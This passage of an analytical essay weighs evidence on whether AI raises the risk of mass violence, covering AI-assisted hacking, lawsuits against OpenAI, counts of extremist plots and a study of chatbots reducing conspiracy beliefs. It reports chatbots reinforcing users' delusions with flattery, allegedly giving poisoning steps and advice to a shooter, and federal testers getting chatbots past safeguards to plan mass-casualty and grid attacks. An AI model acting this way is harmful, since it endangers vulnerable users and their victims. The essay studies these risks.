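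On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

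AI-assisted hacking has spread faster than AI-assisted killing partly because software can carry out most of a hack. Motive probably matters as much. A thief can repeat a successful attack every week and live on the proceeds, whereas a mass killer makes no money and usually dies or goes to prison. The spread of AI-assisted extortion is therefore good evidence for Friedman's claim that individuals can now do what used to take an organisation, but it is poor evidence of how many people would use that power to kill.

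### Germs and poisons

No AI-assisted biological or chemical attack on a crowd was widely known by early December 2026. Someone may still have tried, since a failed or secret plot could easily have gone unreported.

The closest recent prosecution does not appear to involve AI. In October 2026 a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted a 34-year-old man for possessing ricin, a poison that does not spread from person to person (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). He had an earlier conviction for a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge (Salley, 2026, *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*). The new charges are unproven. If they are true, he stayed interested in weapons for 14 years, much longer than Righetti expects of most attackers.

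A man in Charlotte, North Carolina, has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him (KNST AM 790, *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him*, 2026). Like many of the small poisonings in the CBRN databases, the alleged plot involved a single intended victim and a private quarrel.

The other evidence comes from tests. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) discusses a New York Times report that biosecurity experts got detailed suggestions from public chatbots about obtaining and using dangerous germs. In November, federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). These tests are worrying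 evidence about safeguards, but the testers did not intend to hurt anyone, so the results show only what a real attacker might obtain.

### Counting the plots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 (*Tell me how to make a bomb*, 2026).

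Eleven cases are too few to establish that attackers of this kind do not want mass death. Even if none of the eleven plotters wanted it, that would rule out only a share above about 24 per cent among AI-using extremists, at 95 per cent confidence. If the share were one in ten, there would still be a 31 per cent chance of finding none among eleven. The idea of the superempowered individual requires only a far smaller share, perhaps one attacker in thousands.

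The count is somewhat more useful as a check on estimates of how often people attempt attacks. Eleven plots in 22 months is six a year. If 300 million people in those regions used chatbots, which is a guess, there was about one known plot a year for every 50 million users. Righetti's central estimate is that, if AI could help, one in 50 million people without a science degree would try to start an epidemic each year. Plots of every kind should be far more common than attempts to start an epidemic, so his figure is too high, the count misses most plots, or both. Police do not always search a suspect's chat history or publish what they find, and ICCT left out attackers without an extremist cause.

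The number of such cases will grow even if AI has no effect on violence. Once half of all adults use chatbots, we would expect about half of murderers to have used one, just as nearly all murderers now have used a search engine. To show that AI mattered, an investigator has to show that it helped the attacker learn or do something he otherwise couldn't have. The public evidence on Livelsberger and Bartkus doesn't show this. The motorcycle training in Nigeria, which killed more than twice as many fighters as it successfully trained, is a better example of AI changing what attackers did.

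### Whether chatbots change what people want

Eight American states allege that ChatGPT can help create a person's wish to kill, which the calculations so far assume he had before using it. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforces their delusions and helps them plan violence, including mass shootings, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa accuses the chatbot of encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt others.

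OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, but that no system could be perfect. It wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. In response to a private lawsuit over a stalker's delusions, the company said it had trained ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and point people towards real-world help (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*).

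According to Florida's complaint, Stein-Erik Soelberg told ChatGPT in 2025 that he suspected his mother of poisoning him, and it replied that he was not crazy. When she was annoyed with him for switching off a printer, ChatGPT compared her reaction to that of someone "protecting a surveillance asset". He killed her and then himself. The complaint also describes a man in Maine who talked to ChatGPT for several hours a day, came to believe that robots were taking over the world, killed his wife and attacked his mother.

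These are allegations, and it is hard to separate cause from symptom. Soelberg already suspected his mother when he raised the subject. A man who is losing touch with reality may talk to a chatbot all day because he is ill, and people had violent delusions long before chatbots existed. But a friend or a doctor would probably have questioned Soelberg's beliefs, while ChatGPT, by Florida's account, gave him more reasons to hold them.

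Florida's other evidence suggests that ChatGPT often agrees with users excessively, but that violence is rare. A Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations found that ChatGPT answered "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had not finished high school, spent weeks believing that he had broken modern cryptography. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent. Brooks later sued OpenAI, and Florida does not allege that he hurt anybody.

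Both killers in Florida's examples attacked their own families. Delusions like theirs make a person dangerous to whoever he thinks is persecuting him, usually someone close by, and few would make him want millions of strangers dead. But Kallenborn and Ackerman warned that a delusion could include an order to kill everyone, and a chatbot that agreed with that delusion would be much more dangerous than one that agreed with a delusion about a printer.

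The Tumbler Ridge conversations, if Mother Jones described them correctly, combined the two effects. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave the shooter practical advice and something like approval. One reply said "You can still be twisted" and then advised the shooter to be clever about it. If that happens often, assuming that ability and willingness are independent understates the danger. Suppose that among 100 million users, AI makes one in 1,000 able to carry out some attack, and that one in a million, or 100 people, are willing. If ability and willingness are unrelated, the expected number of people who are both able and willing is 0.1. But if half of the willing people became willing during the same long conversations that made them able, there would be about 50.

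Nobody knows whether anything close to half is realistic. Researchers writing for GNET had earlier questioned the evidence behind a warning that chatbots would radicalise people into terrorism. A few lawsuits have not settled the question, because the lawyers chose the worst cases they could find and nobody has counted the people a chatbot talked out of violence.

There is experimental evidence that chatbots can at least talk people out of beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. An AI model then argued against the theory in a short written conversation tailored to each person's answers, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average,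 and the effect had not faded two months later. Belief fell somewhat even among people who considered the theory important to them.

Conspiracy theories have inspired some attacks, so weakening people's belief in them might prevent a few. But the experiment measured belief, not violence, and hardly any of the participants would ever have hurt anyone. They had also agreed to talk to a model that the researchers had instructed to disagree with them. A lonely, angry man can choose the chatbot that agrees with him most, or close the conversation when it disagrees.

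Even so, the experiment and the lawsuits suggest that how a company trains its model to respond can affect what some users believe. AI companies may therefore be able to somewhat reduce or increase the number of people who want to kill.
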